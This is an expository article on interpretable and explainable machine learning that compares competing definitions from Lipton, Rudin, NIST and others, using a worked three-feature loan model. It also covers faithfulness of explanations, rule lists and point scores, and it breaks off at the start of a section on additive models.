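# Interpretable models and explained predictions: definitions, local explanation methods and their reliability

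## Models, predictions and a worked loan example

Interpretable machine learning studies how people can understand what a model does and why it produced a particular output. The field overlaps heavily with explainable artificial intelligence (XAI). Machine-learning models help lenders, courts and doctors make decisions about people. Some are simple enough to understand directly. For the rest, researchers have developed procedures that explain a trained model's behaviour, often one prediction at a time. Much of the debate in the field is about whether these explanations describe the model accurately and how to check that they do.

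### From features to a decision

A model in this sense is a function that takes a list of features, which are facts about a case written as numbers, and returns an output, usually a score. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) describes the models behind credit and insurance scores as mappings from a person's features to an outcome, which an algorithm builds from records of past cases in a learning phase. After that phase the function stays fixed. A prediction is the function's output for one case, whether or not the case concerns the future. If someone needs a yes or no, they set a decision threshold and give one answer for scores above it and the other for scores below it.

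Credit scoring is an old example. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) reports that the American company FICO trains its credit models with logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability. The features include the average age of a person's accounts, the debt ratio and the number of late payments.

An invented loan model, far smaller than FICO's and with coefficients picked for easy arithmetic, is enough to show how the parts fit together. It has three yes/no features, each equal to 1 for yes and 0 for no: high income (I), savings (S) and existing debt (D). The lender computes

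Score = 0.2 + 0.3I + 0.1S + 0.3(I × S) − 0.2D

and approves the loan if the score is 0.45 or above. The product I × S equals 1 only when an applicant has both a high income and savings. Statisticians call such a term an interaction, and here it means that savings add 0.1 to the score of someone on a low income and 0.4 to the score of someone on a high one. Debt takes off 0.2 in every case. Three yes/no features allow eight kinds of applicant, so the whole model fits in a table:

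| I, S, D | High income | Savings | Existing debt | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | no | no | no | 0.2 | deny |
| 001 | no | no | yes | 0.0 | deny |
| 010 | no | yes | no | 0.3 | deny |
| 011 | no | yes | yes | 0.1 | deny |
| 100 | yes | no | no | 0.5 | approve |
| 101 | yes | no | yes | 0.3 | deny |
| 110 | yes | yes | no | 0.9 | approve |
| 111 | yes | yes | yes | 0.7 | approve |

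One applicant has a high income, no savings and a debt. The applicant's score is 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.3, which is 0.15 below the approval threshold, so the lender denies the loan.

The decisions follow a simpler rule than the formula does. The lender approves only applicants who have a high income and either savings or no debt. Nobody on a low income gets a loan, because their best possible score is 0.3. Of the four kinds of high-income applicant, the lender rejects only those who have a debt and no savings.

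The rule leaves out the scores, though. Scores of 0.5 and 0.9 both lead to "approve", and any threshold above 0.3 and no higher than 0.5 would give the same eight decisions. Explaining a score is therefore different from explaining a decision, even for a model this small. Debt lowers every score by the same amount, but it changes the decision in only one of the four combinations of income and savings.

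### Black boxes

The loan model is an interpretable model, meaning that its form lets a person follow how it turns inputs into outputs. Researchers disagree about which models count as interpretable, but a sum over three features qualifies under most definitions. The opposite is a black-box model. According to *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018), a model can be a black box because its function is too complicated for any human to comprehend or because its owner keeps the function secret.

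If the lender kept the formula secret, the loan model would be a black box to applicants, even though the function would be the same. Publishing the formula would solve this problem. An outsider who could submit test applications could also recover the whole table with only eight of them. With thirty yes/no features, however, the table would have more than a billion rows, too many for it to help anyone much.

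Publishing an overly complicated model does not make it understandable. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that neural networks are an odd case. Researchers know all the weights (the numbers set during training), can compute the output for any input, and can alter any part of the network exactly, yet they still do not understand how it works.

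For models like these, people use a post hoc explanation, which is an account of a trained model's behaviour produced by a separate procedure. Some procedures examine the model's internals. Others are model-agnostic, meaning that they only need to give the model inputs and read its outputs. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, favour the model-agnostic kind because one procedure can then explain every type of model, including future ones, and a developer can compare very different models in the same way.

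### Why people ask for explanations

A developer can measure a model's accuracy without looking inside it, by running it on test cases held back from training and counting the errors. Lipton observes that people start to ask for interpretability when this measure fails to capture what they care about, because performance on test data doesn't reflect the consequences of real use. For example, an employer wants a hiring algorithm to be ethical and lawful as well as good at finding productive staff, but nobody knows how to write ethics into the quantity that training optimises. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, similarly attribute the need for interpretability to an incomplete statement of the problem. They distinguish this from uncertainty, which engineers can quantify and reason with, as they do when estimating a missile's position.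 They add that many systems, such as machines that sort mail by postal code, need no explanation, either because errors have little consequence or because long use has shown that the system works.

Debugging is probably the most concrete motive for explaining predictions. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it got 94% of held-out posts right. But an individual prediction they examined rested on words like "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. The held-out posts came from the same collection and shared its quirks, so the problem didn't show up in the accuracy figure. This is a single case, and a favourable one for people who build explanation tools, but more testing on the same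 data would have missed the fault.

Trust is a vaguer motive. Ribeiro and colleagues separate trusting a prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model enough to deploy it. Lipton is warier of the word because, if trust only means confidence that a model performs well, a sufficiently accurate model is already trustworthy and an explanation adds nothing. He suggests that people may care about which cases a model gets wrong as well as how many. If a model errs only where humans also err, letting it make the decisions makes outcomes no worse on average, but a model that fails on cases people find easy may always need human supervision.

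Scientists ask for explanations of a model because they hope to learn about the world from the patterns it has found. Lipton cautions that these patterns are associations, and that an unrecorded third factor may cause both of the things associated. The −0.2 in the loan formula, for example, shows only how the lender scores debt. No explanation of the model, however good, could establish whether debt makes people default.

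The person affected by a decision may want to contest it. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The dispute reached the Court of Justice of the European Union. According to its press release on the ruling, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), whoever is responsible for such a decision must describe the procedure actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data were used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because it is neither concise nor intelligible to most people.

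American lenders have the narrower duty of giving a rejected applicant the principal reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation of the rule, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires that the reasons "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", but it requires little detail. A notice may give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the residence was too short, and the bureau thinks that more than four reasons are unlikely to help anyone. In May 2025 the bureau withdrew a 2022 circular on credit decisions by complex algorithms, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*, but lenders must still give reasons. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) uses rejection notices as a case study of what it means for an explanation to be accurate.

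### The whole model and the single prediction

Doshi-Velez and Kim call an understanding of the patterns in a model as a whole *global*, and an understanding of the reasons for one decision *local*. Their example of a local question is why a lender rejected a particular loan application. The rejected applicant wants the local kind, while a scientist, or an auditor looking for bias, usually needs the global kind.

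For the loan model, the rule about income, savings and debt explains the decisions globally, and anyone who has it can also work out the local reasons. Local reasons are not enough to work out the global rule. Someone who studied only low-income applicants would find that savings and debt never affect the decision, which is true for those applicants but not for the model as a whole. Ribeiro and colleagues note more generally that features that matter globally may not matter in a given case, and vice versa. Local questions can also be harder to answer than global ones. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) shows that, for neural networks and decision trees, finding the smallest set of features sufficient to fix a model's output is computationally simpler globally than locally.

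Local explanations come in several forms. A feature attribution gives each feature a number for its share in the prediction. A surrogate model is a simple model fitted to imitate the complicated one, sometimes only for inputs close to the one being explained. A counterfactual explanation describes a nearby input that would have received a different decision. If the person could make that change, researchers call it recourse. Language models can also write a self-explanation, their own statement of why they gave an answer.

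Many attributions depend on a reference, or baseline, which is the input or population used for comparison. For example, the CFPB's comment allows a lender to pick the principal reasons from a credit score by finding the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below either the average of people who only just passed or the average of all applicants. Those averages can differ, so the same person with the same score could receive two different lists of reasons, both acceptable to the regulator. A related concern is stability, which is whether an explanation stays much the same after a slight change to the input, a setting or the random seed (the number that starts off a program's random choices).

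### Fidelity and faithfulness

Fidelity is how closely an explanation's outputs agree with the model's outputs in a stated region. Guidotti and colleagues measure it the same way as accuracy, but compare the explanation's outputs with the black-box model's outputs instead of the correct answers. An explanation that reproduces all of the model's outputs, including its mistakes, therefore has perfect fidelity.

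The words "in a stated region" matter because an explanation can match the model in most cases and still be wrong about the one being explained. Suppose someone summarises the loan model as "approve if income is high". The summary matches the lender's decision in seven of the table's eight rows, a fidelity of 87.5% if every row counts equally. It is wrong only for high income, no savings and a debt, which is the applicant's own row. Rudin makes a similar objection to explanations in general, arguing that one that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and that a user who cannot tell which cases are wrong has no reason to rely on it in any of them. That seems too strong for a developer looking for broad faults, who can tolerate some misses, but it is about right for a person contesting a single decision.

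*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. An explanation can have high fidelity without being faithful. Rudin gives the example of models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Most of these models use age and criminal history but not race, which is correlated with both in the data. A second model built on race could therefore reproduce the predictions fairly well and yield the explanation that a person is high-risk because they are black. That explanation would be a false description of what the first model computed. Rudin thinks that journalists at ProPublica made this mistake about COMPAS, a proprietary risk score that American courts use, when they fitted a model that included race and concluded that COMPAS depended on it.

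Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the model give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the intermediate steps match as well. Behavioural faithfulness in their sense is close to what others call fidelity. Even the full loan rule does not meet the stricter standard. It names the right features and gets all eight decisions right, but the lender adds up points and compares the total with 0.45, and never checks whether someone has "savings or no debt". The difference may not matter to the applicant, but it should matter to a manager who plans to raise the threshold to 0.6. High-income applicants with neither savings nor debt score 0.5, so they would lose their loans, and nobody could foresee that from the rule.

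Jacovi and Goldberg also insist on separating faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They describe a judge who sees a risk prediction with a believable but false account of how the model reached it, and suggest that this may be the worst case. In their view, asking people whether an explanation looks right does not test its faithfulness, because anyone who could judge that would already understand the model.

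Usage varies, and Shanklin and colleagues note that some papers treat "fidelity" and "faithfulness" as synonyms. They also show that common tests of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. This is partly because nobody can directly observe a large model's decision process, so researchers rely on proxies with differing assumptions, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes for language models. The loan model, by contrast, has a visible formula and only eight possible inputs, so anyone can check an explanation of the applicant's 0.3, or of the refusal, by hand. A method that passes this check on three features may still fail on a network with billions of weights, but a failure on three features can't be attributed to the model's size.

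## What "interpretable" and "explainable" are taken to mean

Almost every definition of an interpretable model covers the loan formula, but for different reasons, and these start to matter for larger models. Researchers also disagree about whether "explainable" means the same as "interpretable". *Inherently Interpretable Machine Learning* (Zschech, Weinzierl and Kraus, 2026) sets out side by side the wording of 13 works, some of which use the two words in opposite senses.

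### Working through a model by hand

Lipton separates transparency, which is about how a model works, from post hoc interpretation, which is about what else people can learn from it. Post hoc interpretations include written explanations, pictures of what a network has learned, and examples, such as earlier tumours that resemble the one a doctor is looking at. They can be useful without revealing how the model works. Lipton thinks people are interpretable only in this way, if at all, because how someone makes a decision may be separate from how they explain it.

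Lipton divides transparency into three levels. A model is *simulatable* if a person can take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation in reasonable time. The loan formula takes a few seconds. For a network with a billion weights, someone doing one multiplication per second without a break would need almost 32 years to work out a single prediction. He admits that "reasonable" is subjective, but points out that human limits keep the ambiguity within a few orders of magnitude.

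A large model may need little computation for a single prediction, so he suggests that simulatability may need two versions, one based on the size of the model and one based on the work behind a prediction. A decision tree is a series of questions that branches after each answer. A tree that is thirty yes/no questions deep can have more than a billion end points, yet any one applicant answers only thirty questions. An applicant who was refused could follow every step of that decision and still not know how the tree classifies anyone else.

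A model is *decomposable* if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. A model with anonymous or heavily processed features is not decomposable, however simple its arithmetic. Lipton warns that even the weights of a linear model, which adds up weighted features, can mislead. For example, the weight that links vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

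The loan formula has a similar weakness. Suppose the lender records N, "no savings", in place of S. Substituting S = 1 − N gives

Score = 0.3 + 0.6I − 0.1N − 0.3(I × N) − 0.2D

All eight scores are the same as before, but the coefficient on income has changed from 0.3 to 0.6. Both coefficients are correct, because a high income adds 0.3 for someone without savings and 0.6 for someone with them. So even with only three features, a reader who takes either coefficient as "the weight of income" has misunderstood the model.

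*Algorithmic transparency* concerns the training procedure. Training a linear model provably reaches a unique solution, even on a new dataset. Lipton notes that deep learning has no such guarantee. This kind of transparency doesn't apply to the loan formula, because nobody trained it.

Lipton concludes that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are not inherently interpretable, and that a big enough one can be less transparent than a compact neural network. An artificial neuron, the basic unit of a network, multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. With weights of 2 for income, 1 for savings and −1 for debt, and approval at a total of 2 or more, a single neuron reproduces all eight of the lender's decisions. The refused applicant gets 2 − 1 = 1. Most people could work out this network's output in their heads, which nobody could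 do for a linear model with ten thousand weights.

Linear models also often need heavily engineered features to match the accuracy of deep networks, which can start from raw inputs that people recognise. Choosing the linear model may then gain algorithmic transparency but lose decomposability. These points refute the claim that some *types* of model are interpretable whatever their size. They do little to show that the networks people worry about are interpretable, because those networks are far too big to simulate and their individual weights have no obvious meaning.

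Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues adopt the three levels in their much-cited 2019 survey, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, but nest them, so that every simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. They also describe algorithmic transparency as a user's ability to understand how the model turns its input into its output, whereas Lipton was writing about training. The loan formula meets all three levels as they describe them.

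On Lipton's reading, the nesting fails because a person can simulate the neuron above completely even if its training has no unique solution. Weights of 3, 1 and −1 with a threshold of 2.5 would give the same eight decisions, as would countless other settings, and a training procedure could stop at any of them. Two papers that call a model "algorithmically transparent" could therefore be making different claims.

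### Definitions centred on the person

Other definitions are based on what people understand. Doshi-Velez and Kim, quoted by Zschech and colleagues, call a system interpretable if it can be explained or presented to people in terms they understand. Guidotti and colleagues give almost the same definition.

The definition does not specify what is to be explained. Broniatowski (2021) quotes it in *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* with the word "output" inserted in brackets, which turns a definition about systems in general into one about their predictions. The loan table meets the definition for anyone who can read a table. A large network also meets it if it comes with a presentation people can follow. The wording does not require the presentation to be true, so a believable but false account would also qualify, which can hardly be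 what Doshi-Velez and Kim intended.

Miller (2019), in the same collection of quotations, defines interpretability as "the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision", which he credits to Biran and Cotton. Interpretability is then a matter of degree. An applicant who learns that a debt without savings leads to refusal understands the cause fairly well, and a manager with the formula also knows how far the score fell short. An observer of a large network may understand the cause of one output, such as the word "Posting" in the newsgroup classifier, but very little about the rest.

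Miller explicitly equates interpretability with explainability. He regards explanation as one way to reach understanding, alongside others such as making decisions that are easier to understand in the first place. Molnar (2025) defines interpretability in nearly identical words but calls explainability the stronger term, because it requires interpretability and additional context.

According to Silva, Freitas and Handschuh (2019), in *On the Semantic Interpretability of Artificial Intelligence Models*, Biran and Cotton themselves separate research on interpretable models from research on interpreting and justifying predictions. They call a system interpretable only if people can understand its internal operations. A system can justify its output without meeting that condition. If the lender kept its formula secret and wrote that "people with debts and no savings often struggle to repay",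 it would have justified the refusal without revealing how it adds up points. Similarly, a chatbot's stated reasons may be good reasons for its answer without describing how the network produced it.

### Limits on a model's form

Rudin defines interpretability by how a model is built. She says an interpretable model is usually "constrained in model form" so that it is useful to someone or obeys what people know about the domain. One such constraint is monotonicity, where the output only moves in one direction as a feature increases. Another is additivity, where each feature contributes separately. The loan formula is monotonic, since more income or savings never lowers the score and more debt never raises it, but it is not additive because of the I × S term.

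For tables of meaningful features, Rudin often favours sparse models, which use few features, because she holds that people can handle only seven things at once, give or take two. Sparsity may not help in other domains, so she describes a spectrum. It runs from models in which people understand how all the variables work together to models with a light constraint, such as an output that must rise with one particular variable. A bank's network with billions of weights would fall on this spectrum if the bank forced its scores to rise with income, even though no one could simulate the network.

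Rudin describes a usage in which an explanation is a second model that is supposed to reproduce most of a black box's behaviour. In this sense, the rule "approve if income is high" is an explanation, but the lender's formula is not. She considers the word "explanation" misleading here and would prefer "summaries of predictions" or "trends". She also argues that high-stakes decisions should not rest on such explanations, but a person can accept the definition without accepting that argument.

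### The same words in opposite senses

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues criticize researchers for using "interpretability" and "explainability" interchangeably. They define interpretability as a passive characteristic, the degree to which a model makes sense to an observer as it stands, and explainability as an active one, covering anything a model does to clarify its inner workings. They also tie explainability to an audience, because details that clarify a model for one group may mean nothing to another. In their view, even logistic regression may need a post hoc explanation for non-experts.

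On this account the loan formula is interpretable but gives no reasons, so the lender would have to supply them in a notice. A chatbot that writes out reasons is the opposite case, and whether it counts as explainable depends on which of the survey's definitions is used. The definition that mentions the audience doesn't require explanations to be accurate. An earlier entry in the survey's list of terms describes an explanation as an accurate proxy for the decision maker, which would rule out a chatbot's false reasons. The same list defines interpretability as an "ability to explain", which seems inconsistent with calling it passive.

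Berente and colleagues (2021), also quoted by Zschech and colleagues, use the two words the other way round. They say interpretability depends on the particular person, including their literacy and how they learn. They treat explainability as a property of the algorithm, which is explainable if at least some party can understand it. By these definitions, the loan formula is explainable regardless of who reads it, but it is interpretable to the manager and perhaps not to the applicant.

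Publications from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguish the two terms in yet another way. One of them, a report by Broniatowski, uses experimental psychology to argue that explanations and interpretations are distinct mental representations. An explanation describes the mechanism that produced an output, usually in technical detail. An interpretation conveys what the output means to someone who has to act on it. His example is a system that recommends rejecting an application to rent a home. The explanation gives the model's coefficients, plugs in the applicant's values and shows that the result falls below the threshold. The interpretation is that the applicant is a risk because they have no rental history, which also suggests what they could do about it.

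For the loan, the explanation would be that 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.3, which is less than 0.45. The interpretation might be "you have debts and nothing to fall back on". Rudin would say the arithmetic is available because the model is *interpretable*, whereas Broniatowski calls it the *explanation*.

NIST's *AI RMF 1.0*, the agency's general framework for managing AI risks, follows Broniatowski. It links explainability to how a system made a decision, and interpretability to why it did so and what the decision means to the user. The framework's wording may change, since NIST is updating it, according to a notice on the agency's *Measure* page.

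A third NIST document, *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), defines explanation more loosely. Any evidence, support or reasoning about an output or process counts, whether or not it is correct or intelligible. Phillips and colleagues treat accuracy and meaningfulness as separate principles, and they list self-interpretable models and post hoc explanations as two kinds of explainable AI. If the lender gave a false reason for the refusal, it would count as an (inaccurate) explanation under this definition but not in Broniatowski's report, which requires an explanation to describe the mechanism accurately. The two documents came out five months apart, and Broniatowski is an author of both.

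In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) swap Broniatowski's meanings of the two terms. In their glossary, an "interpretation attempt" is meant to help developers and domain experts understand how a model works from the inside, and an "explanation attempt" is meant to make its decisions understandable to end users so that they trust it. A developer who traces the loan arithmetic is seeking an explanation in Broniatowski's sense and an interpretation in the sense Afroogh and colleagues use.

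Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, finds three positions in the literature. Some authors think interpretability comes first and a transparent model's outputs can be explained by default. Others hold the reverse, that every explainable model is interpretable but some interpretable models yield no valid explanation. The rest treat the words as synonyms. Zhong proposes defining interpretability as how far an observer can derive a meaningful understanding of something, and explainability as the capacity to construct an account and communicate it. An analyst interprets the model and gives an account of it to a recipient, who must then interpret the account and may understand it differently from what the analyst meant.

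### Mechanistic interpretability

The term "mechanistic interpretability" fits badly into most of these schemes. It means the study of how a trained network's components work together to produce its outputs. The single loan neuron is quick to study in this way. Its weights of 1 for savings and −1 for debt cancel, so savings make up for a debt. In a large network, researchers look for comparable mechanisms among billions of weights, and the mechanisms they find may be complicated too.

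This is called interpretability, but researchers do it after training, on networks that nobody built to be readable, so Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, list it among post hoc explanation methods. Under NIST's framework it would be explainability, since it describes mechanisms. Afroogh and colleagues label it an "explanation attempt", although elsewhere they use the word interpretation for understanding a model from the inside.

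Lipton's scheme probably accommodates mechanistic interpretability best, because it separates aims from techniques. Mechanistic interpretability aims for transparency, meaning an understanding of how the model works, but uses post hoc methods. Lipton wrote that the division between transparency and post hoc interpretation is not absolute, because some post hoc techniques are meant to establish what a model's parameters do. A successful mechanistic analysis would improve people's understanding of a network, but the network still wouldn't be an interpretable model in Rudin's sense, because its form would be as unconstrained as before.

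### How many papers define their aim

In a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Moshkovitz and colleagues use "interpretable" for models whose decision logic designers specify explicitly and keep simple enough for humans to manage. They use "explainable AI" for post hoc methods. They argue that researchers have developed methods before deciding what the methods should achieve, and to support this they examined 617 papers on explainability from the conferences NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. They give the years as 2023 and 2024, although their detailed results also include ICLR 2025.

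They searched abstracts for words such as "interpretable" and "explainability", then had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, pick out the relevant papers and answer 20 yes/no questions about the claims in each one. By this count, 77% of the papers proposed a new method, and only 11% contained a formal definition of interpretability or explainability. About 20% were presented as mainly theoretical, but their theory usually dealt with side issues. In a smaller check on 2025 papers from a computer vision conference and a language-processing conference, the model found formal definitions in none of the vision papers and about 4% of the language papers.

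To test the language model, the authors answered 25 randomly chosen questions about particular papers themselves, and their answers matched the model's on 22 (88%). A sample that small is compatible with a true agreement rate of roughly 69% to 97%. It also averages little more than one check per question, so it provides almost no evidence about the accuracy of the 11% figure.

Some of the model's other labels seem inconsistent. It classed half of the papers as mainly about models that are interpretable by construction and only a quarter as mainly about post hoc explanation. Yet it put 19% under mechanistic interpretability and 18% under feature attribution, both of which the authors regard as post hoc. Overlap between the topics could explain this, but the model may also have misapplied the terms. None of this weakens the general finding much. Even if the true share of papers with a formal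 definition were twice the model's estimate, nearly four in five would still lack one.

### Whether to fix the terms

The main argument for fixed terms is that they make claims testable. Lipton suspects that claims about interpretability have a "quasi-scientific character" when nobody specifies which kind they mean. Someone who claims transparency can demonstrate it directly once the level is clear, while someone who claims that a post hoc method works should state its objective and show that the method achieves it. Afroogh and colleagues say more bluntly that vague terms let defenders of the field stay flexible when critics confront them with poor results. Broniatowski adds the practical reason that, with separate terms, standards could cover a system's technical features separately from its usefulness to a particular group.

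Some researchers doubt that one definition could suit every case. Rudin holds that an all-purpose definition is impossible because interpretability is specific to a domain. Broniatowski, who wants standards, nevertheless compares interpretability with qualities such as flexibility and resilience. Engineers have struggled for two decades to measure these in a standard way because they depend so much on context. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues add that philosophers have proposed general theories of explanation and that none has survived criticism.

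Moshkovitz and colleagues reject the view that definitions can wait, which draws on the history of deep learning. Researchers there found methods that worked long before anybody had a theory of them, and the same might happen with explanations. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that deep learning had a clear signal of progress in the accuracy of its predictions, while research on explanations has nothing comparable. This seems right, because an inaccurate explanation can look just as good as an accurate one and so is harder to detect than a classifier's errors on test data.

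The two sides are closer than they sound, and Rudin co-wrote the position paper. It recommends that researchers state in each paper what they are explaining and to whom, in words if mathematics doesn't suit the problem, rather than all adopt one definition. Its example of a clear objective is counterfactual explanation, which means finding the smallest change to the input that would alter the prediction. For the refused applicant, clearing the debt and acquiring savings each count as one change, and anyone can confirm from the table that either would bring approval. Researchers can test an objective like this without agreeing on what "explanation" means in general, and a manager or an auditor can still want a different kind of explanation.

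### Explanation questions as causal questions

In *Position*, Karimi (2026) thinks that explanations have a causal ground truth. He sorts explanation methods by which of six questions they address. Two are about data (what explains its distribution and what factors generate it), two are about the model (how it turns inputs into outputs and how its internal mechanisms function), and two are about a decision (why the model made it and why it would have been different for a different input). For example, "Why are most successful applicants male?" is about the world that produced the data, while "How can I change my loan rejection?" is about a decision.

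Karimi would answer all six with a structural causal model. It has a set of variables, an equation for computing each variable from its direct causes and outside influences, and the probabilities of those outside influences. One can use it to answer observational questions (which things occur together), interventional ones (what happens if someone sets a variable to a given value) and counterfactual ones (what would have happened in this case if a variable had been different). To answer a counterfactual question, one infers the outside influences from what actually happened, changes the variable and recomputes the rest.

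The loan formula is already a small causal model of the lender's decision, so setting the refused applicant's debt to 0 correctly gives a score of 0.5. But the formula doesn't cover how applicants' circumstances affect each other. For example, someone with a high income, savings and a debt scores 0.7, and removing only the debt raises the score to 0.9. If that person uses up their savings to repay the debt, however, their score falls to 0.5. Although 0.9 is the correct output of the lender's model when only the debt changes, predicting the person's actual score after repayment requires a causal model of household finances.

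Karimi supports his position with two theorems. The first is that the true causal model is sufficient to answer all six questions accurately and completely. The second is that it is necessary, because any model that differs from it in an equation or in its probabilities gets at least one question wrong. Both depend heavily on how he sets up the problem. He defines an accurate and complete answer as one that matches the true causal model, which makes sufficiency close to automatic. To prove necessity, he assumes that any two different causal models give different answers to at least one of the six questions, which is more or less the conclusion.

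He anticipates the charge of tautology and compares the true causal model to the best theoretically possible classifier, which nobody ever has but which defines what others approximate. This is a reasonable definition of the target, but it doesn't prove that explanation research needs causal models in practice. He accepts that explanations based on correlation may be enough for spotting patterns, biases or anomalies.

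Karimi also concedes that his approach replaces one hard problem with another, since researchers can rarely recover the true causal model from data. For large networks, developers with full access to the weights already have an exact causal model of the computation. Karimi calls mechanistic interpretability a successful case of exact causal discovery, but adds that tracking billions of low-level parts is beyond human comprehension. He proposes grouping the parts into fewer variables that people can understand. If that is necessary, a true causal model is sufficient for computing correct answers but not for understanding, which leaves open the earlier question of what a person can follow. He also reports that some critics doubt that structural causal models suit human explanation at all, because people reason about objects, forces and what a reasonable person would have done.

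### The definitions compared

The "object" in this table is the thing that an author's term describes or explains.

| Author | Term | Object | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipton | Transparency | Model, its parts or its training | A person can work through the whole, give each part a meaning, or prove how training will end |
| Lipton | Post hoc interpretation | Model or prediction | It achieves a stated objective |
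| Doshi-Velez and Kim | Interpretability | Left open | A human understands the presentation |
| Miller | Interpretability, same as explainability | Prediction | An observer understands the cause, to some degree |
| Biran and Cotton | Interpretable model | Model | People understand its internal operations |
| Biran and Cotton | Justification | Prediction | The system gives reasons for its output |
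| Barredo Arrieta and colleagues | Interpretability (passive) | Model | It makes sense to an observer as it stands |
| Barredo Arrieta and colleagues | Explainability (active) | Model | Its details and reasons are clear to a given audience |
| Berente and colleagues | Interpretability | Model, for one person | That person understands what it is doing |
| Berente and colleagues | Explainability | Model | At least some party can understand it |
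| Rudin | Interpretable model | Model | Its form makes it useful to someone or fits knowledge of the domain |
| Rudin | Explanation | Model | A second model reproduces most of its behaviour |
| Broniatowski; NIST | Explainability | Mechanism behind a prediction | The account describes how the system produced it |
| Broniatowski; NIST | Interpretability | Prediction | The user grasps what it means for their purpose |
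| Phillips and colleagues | Explanation | Prediction or process | The system supplies evidence or reasons, right or wrong |
| Zhong | Explainability | Event or prediction | Someone can construct and communicate an account of it |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | Interpretable model | Model | Its logic is explicit by design and simple enough for humans |
| Karimi | Accurate and complete answer | Data, model or prediction | It matches the true causal model |

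## Models that people can read, and how accurate they are

Most interpretable models belong to a few families. Linear models, rule lists, small decision trees and additive models are used for tables of data, while networks that compare an image with stored examples are used for pictures. Readers can check different things in each family.

### Linear models and point scores

Most weights in a sparse linear model are zero, so a reader can quickly see which features affect the result and by how much.

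A point score is a sparse linear model whose weights are small whole numbers. Doctors have designed hundreds of them by hand, according to Rudin, and criminologists have used them since 1928. She also gives an example made by an algorithm, RiskSLIM, which predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested within three years. It adds one point for two or more prior arrests, another for a longer record, one for an arrest under a local ordinance and one for being aged 18 to 24. It subtracts a point for being 40 or over. The totals from −1 to 4 correspond to risks of 11.9%, 26.9%, 50.0%, 73.1%, 88.1% and 95.3%, which follow the formula

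Risk = 1 / (1 + e^(1 − score))

Each extra point therefore multiplies the odds of arrest by e, about 2.7. A 22-year-old with two prior arrests, neither under a local ordinance, scores 2 and has a predicted risk of 73.1%.

RiskSLIM chooses whole-number weights between −10 and 10 to minimise the prediction error plus a penalty for each nonzero weight. Rounding the weights of an ordinary logistic regression is much easier, but Rudin says the results tend to be inaccurate.

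The single neuron that reproduced the lender's decisions, with its weights of 2, 1 and −1, is also a point score.

### Rule lists and small trees

A rule list is a chain of if-then statements in which the first one that fits a case settles the prediction. CORELS (Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists) is an algorithm that learns such lists from data. Rudin shows the list it produced from data on Broward County, Florida, for predicting arrest within two years:

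- If the person is aged 18–20 and male, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21–23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

Anyone can apply this list and dispute its rules. It predicts an arrest for a 19-year-old man with no record but not for a 19-year-old woman with no record. Rudin describes the list as using only age and past crimes, although its first rule also uses sex.

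CORELS searches for the list that minimises

Share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

where λ is the price of a rule. If λ is 0.01, a rule earns its place only by removing at least one percentage point of error.

Suppose CORELS had to learn the lender's decisions from the eight rows of the loan table. The list "deny if income is low; otherwise deny if there is a debt and no savings; otherwise approve" makes no errors and has two rules, so at λ = 0.01 its objective is 0.02. The shorter list "deny if income is low; otherwise approve" gets one row in eight wrong, so its objective is 0.125 + 0.01 = 0.135, and CORELS would choose the longer list. At λ = 0.2 the objective is 0.4 for the longer list and 0.325 for the shorter one. CORELS would then choose the shorter list, although it is less accurate, and the row it gets wrong could be the refused applicant's.

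Rudin says that trying every possible list could take until the end of the universe, even for a fairly small dataset. CORELS uses theorems to discard large groups of lists that cannot contain the best one, so the list it returns is provably the best for that objective. It solved the Broward County problem in under a minute. Older methods choose one condition at a time and don't prove that the combination they find is the best, so they may use 200 conditions where five would do. If such a model performs badly, nobody can tell whether the search failed or the data don't suit short rules.

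A small decision tree allows the same checks. For the loan, it would test income first, then savings if income is high, then debt if there are no savings. An applicant's results on these tests are the complete reason for the decision.

### Additive models and the asthma case

A generalized additive model (GAM) replaces the fixed weights of a linear model with curves. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) gives the general form as

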